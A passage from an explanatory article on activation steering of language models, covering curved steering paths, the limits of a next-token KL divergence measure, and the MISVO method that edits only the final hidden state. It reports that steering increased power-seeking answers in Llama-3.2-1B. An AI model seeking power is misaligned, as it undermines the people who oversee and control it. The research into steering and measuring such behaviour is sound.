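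For broader behaviours, the results are mixed. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) transforms hidden states with polynomial functions, steers in a straight line there, and maps the result back, which produces a curved path through the original space. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight path. But it raised a rudeness score by only 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for a straight path. These tests measured the strength of the intended effect, so they do not show whether curved paths cause fewer side effects.

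### Beyond the next token

Verb endings suit these methods unusually well because each verb has a clear counterpart and the attribute shows in a single token. Honesty has no such list of pairs, and a dishonest answer may differ from an honest one in its whole content. The factorisation condition therefore has no obvious meaning for honesty, and minimising the total change in predictions may not minimise the unwanted changes. Wurgaft and colleagues also do not test refusal or flattery.

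Even with a suitable attribute, G measures only the effect on one next-token prediction, as PPLM's KL penalty does. A step can therefore have no measured effect on that prediction and still change a pronoun several words later.

Weighting by G may even encourage such a step. In the example where the third entry barely affects the output distribution, the plain gradient moves that entry by 0.002, the regularised step by 0.006 and the unregularised step by 0.357. If the third entry carried information for later sentences, the unregularised step would do the most damage, even though it causes the least measured disruption.

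Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, analyse how adding a steering vector to the final hidden state at each position affects the whole response. The gradient of the full KL divergence combines the direct effect on the current token's probabilities, which a matrix like H describes, with the effect of the chosen token on everything that follows. For small vectors and a fixed response length, they prove that leaving out the second effect causes an error that grows no faster than the square of the vectors' size. The bound also grows with the number of positions, so if the response is twice as long, the vectors must be roughly half as large for the bound to be equally tight.

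The paper's method, MISVO, uses sampled responses to estimate how to raise a reward and subtracts a penalty based on the direct effect. On Reddit questions and programming problems, it achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Its responses were about as coherent and varied as those chosen by picking the best of several unsteered responses. Like RE-Control, MISVO edits only the final hidden state, so neither the proof nor these results cover edits that change the key-value cache.
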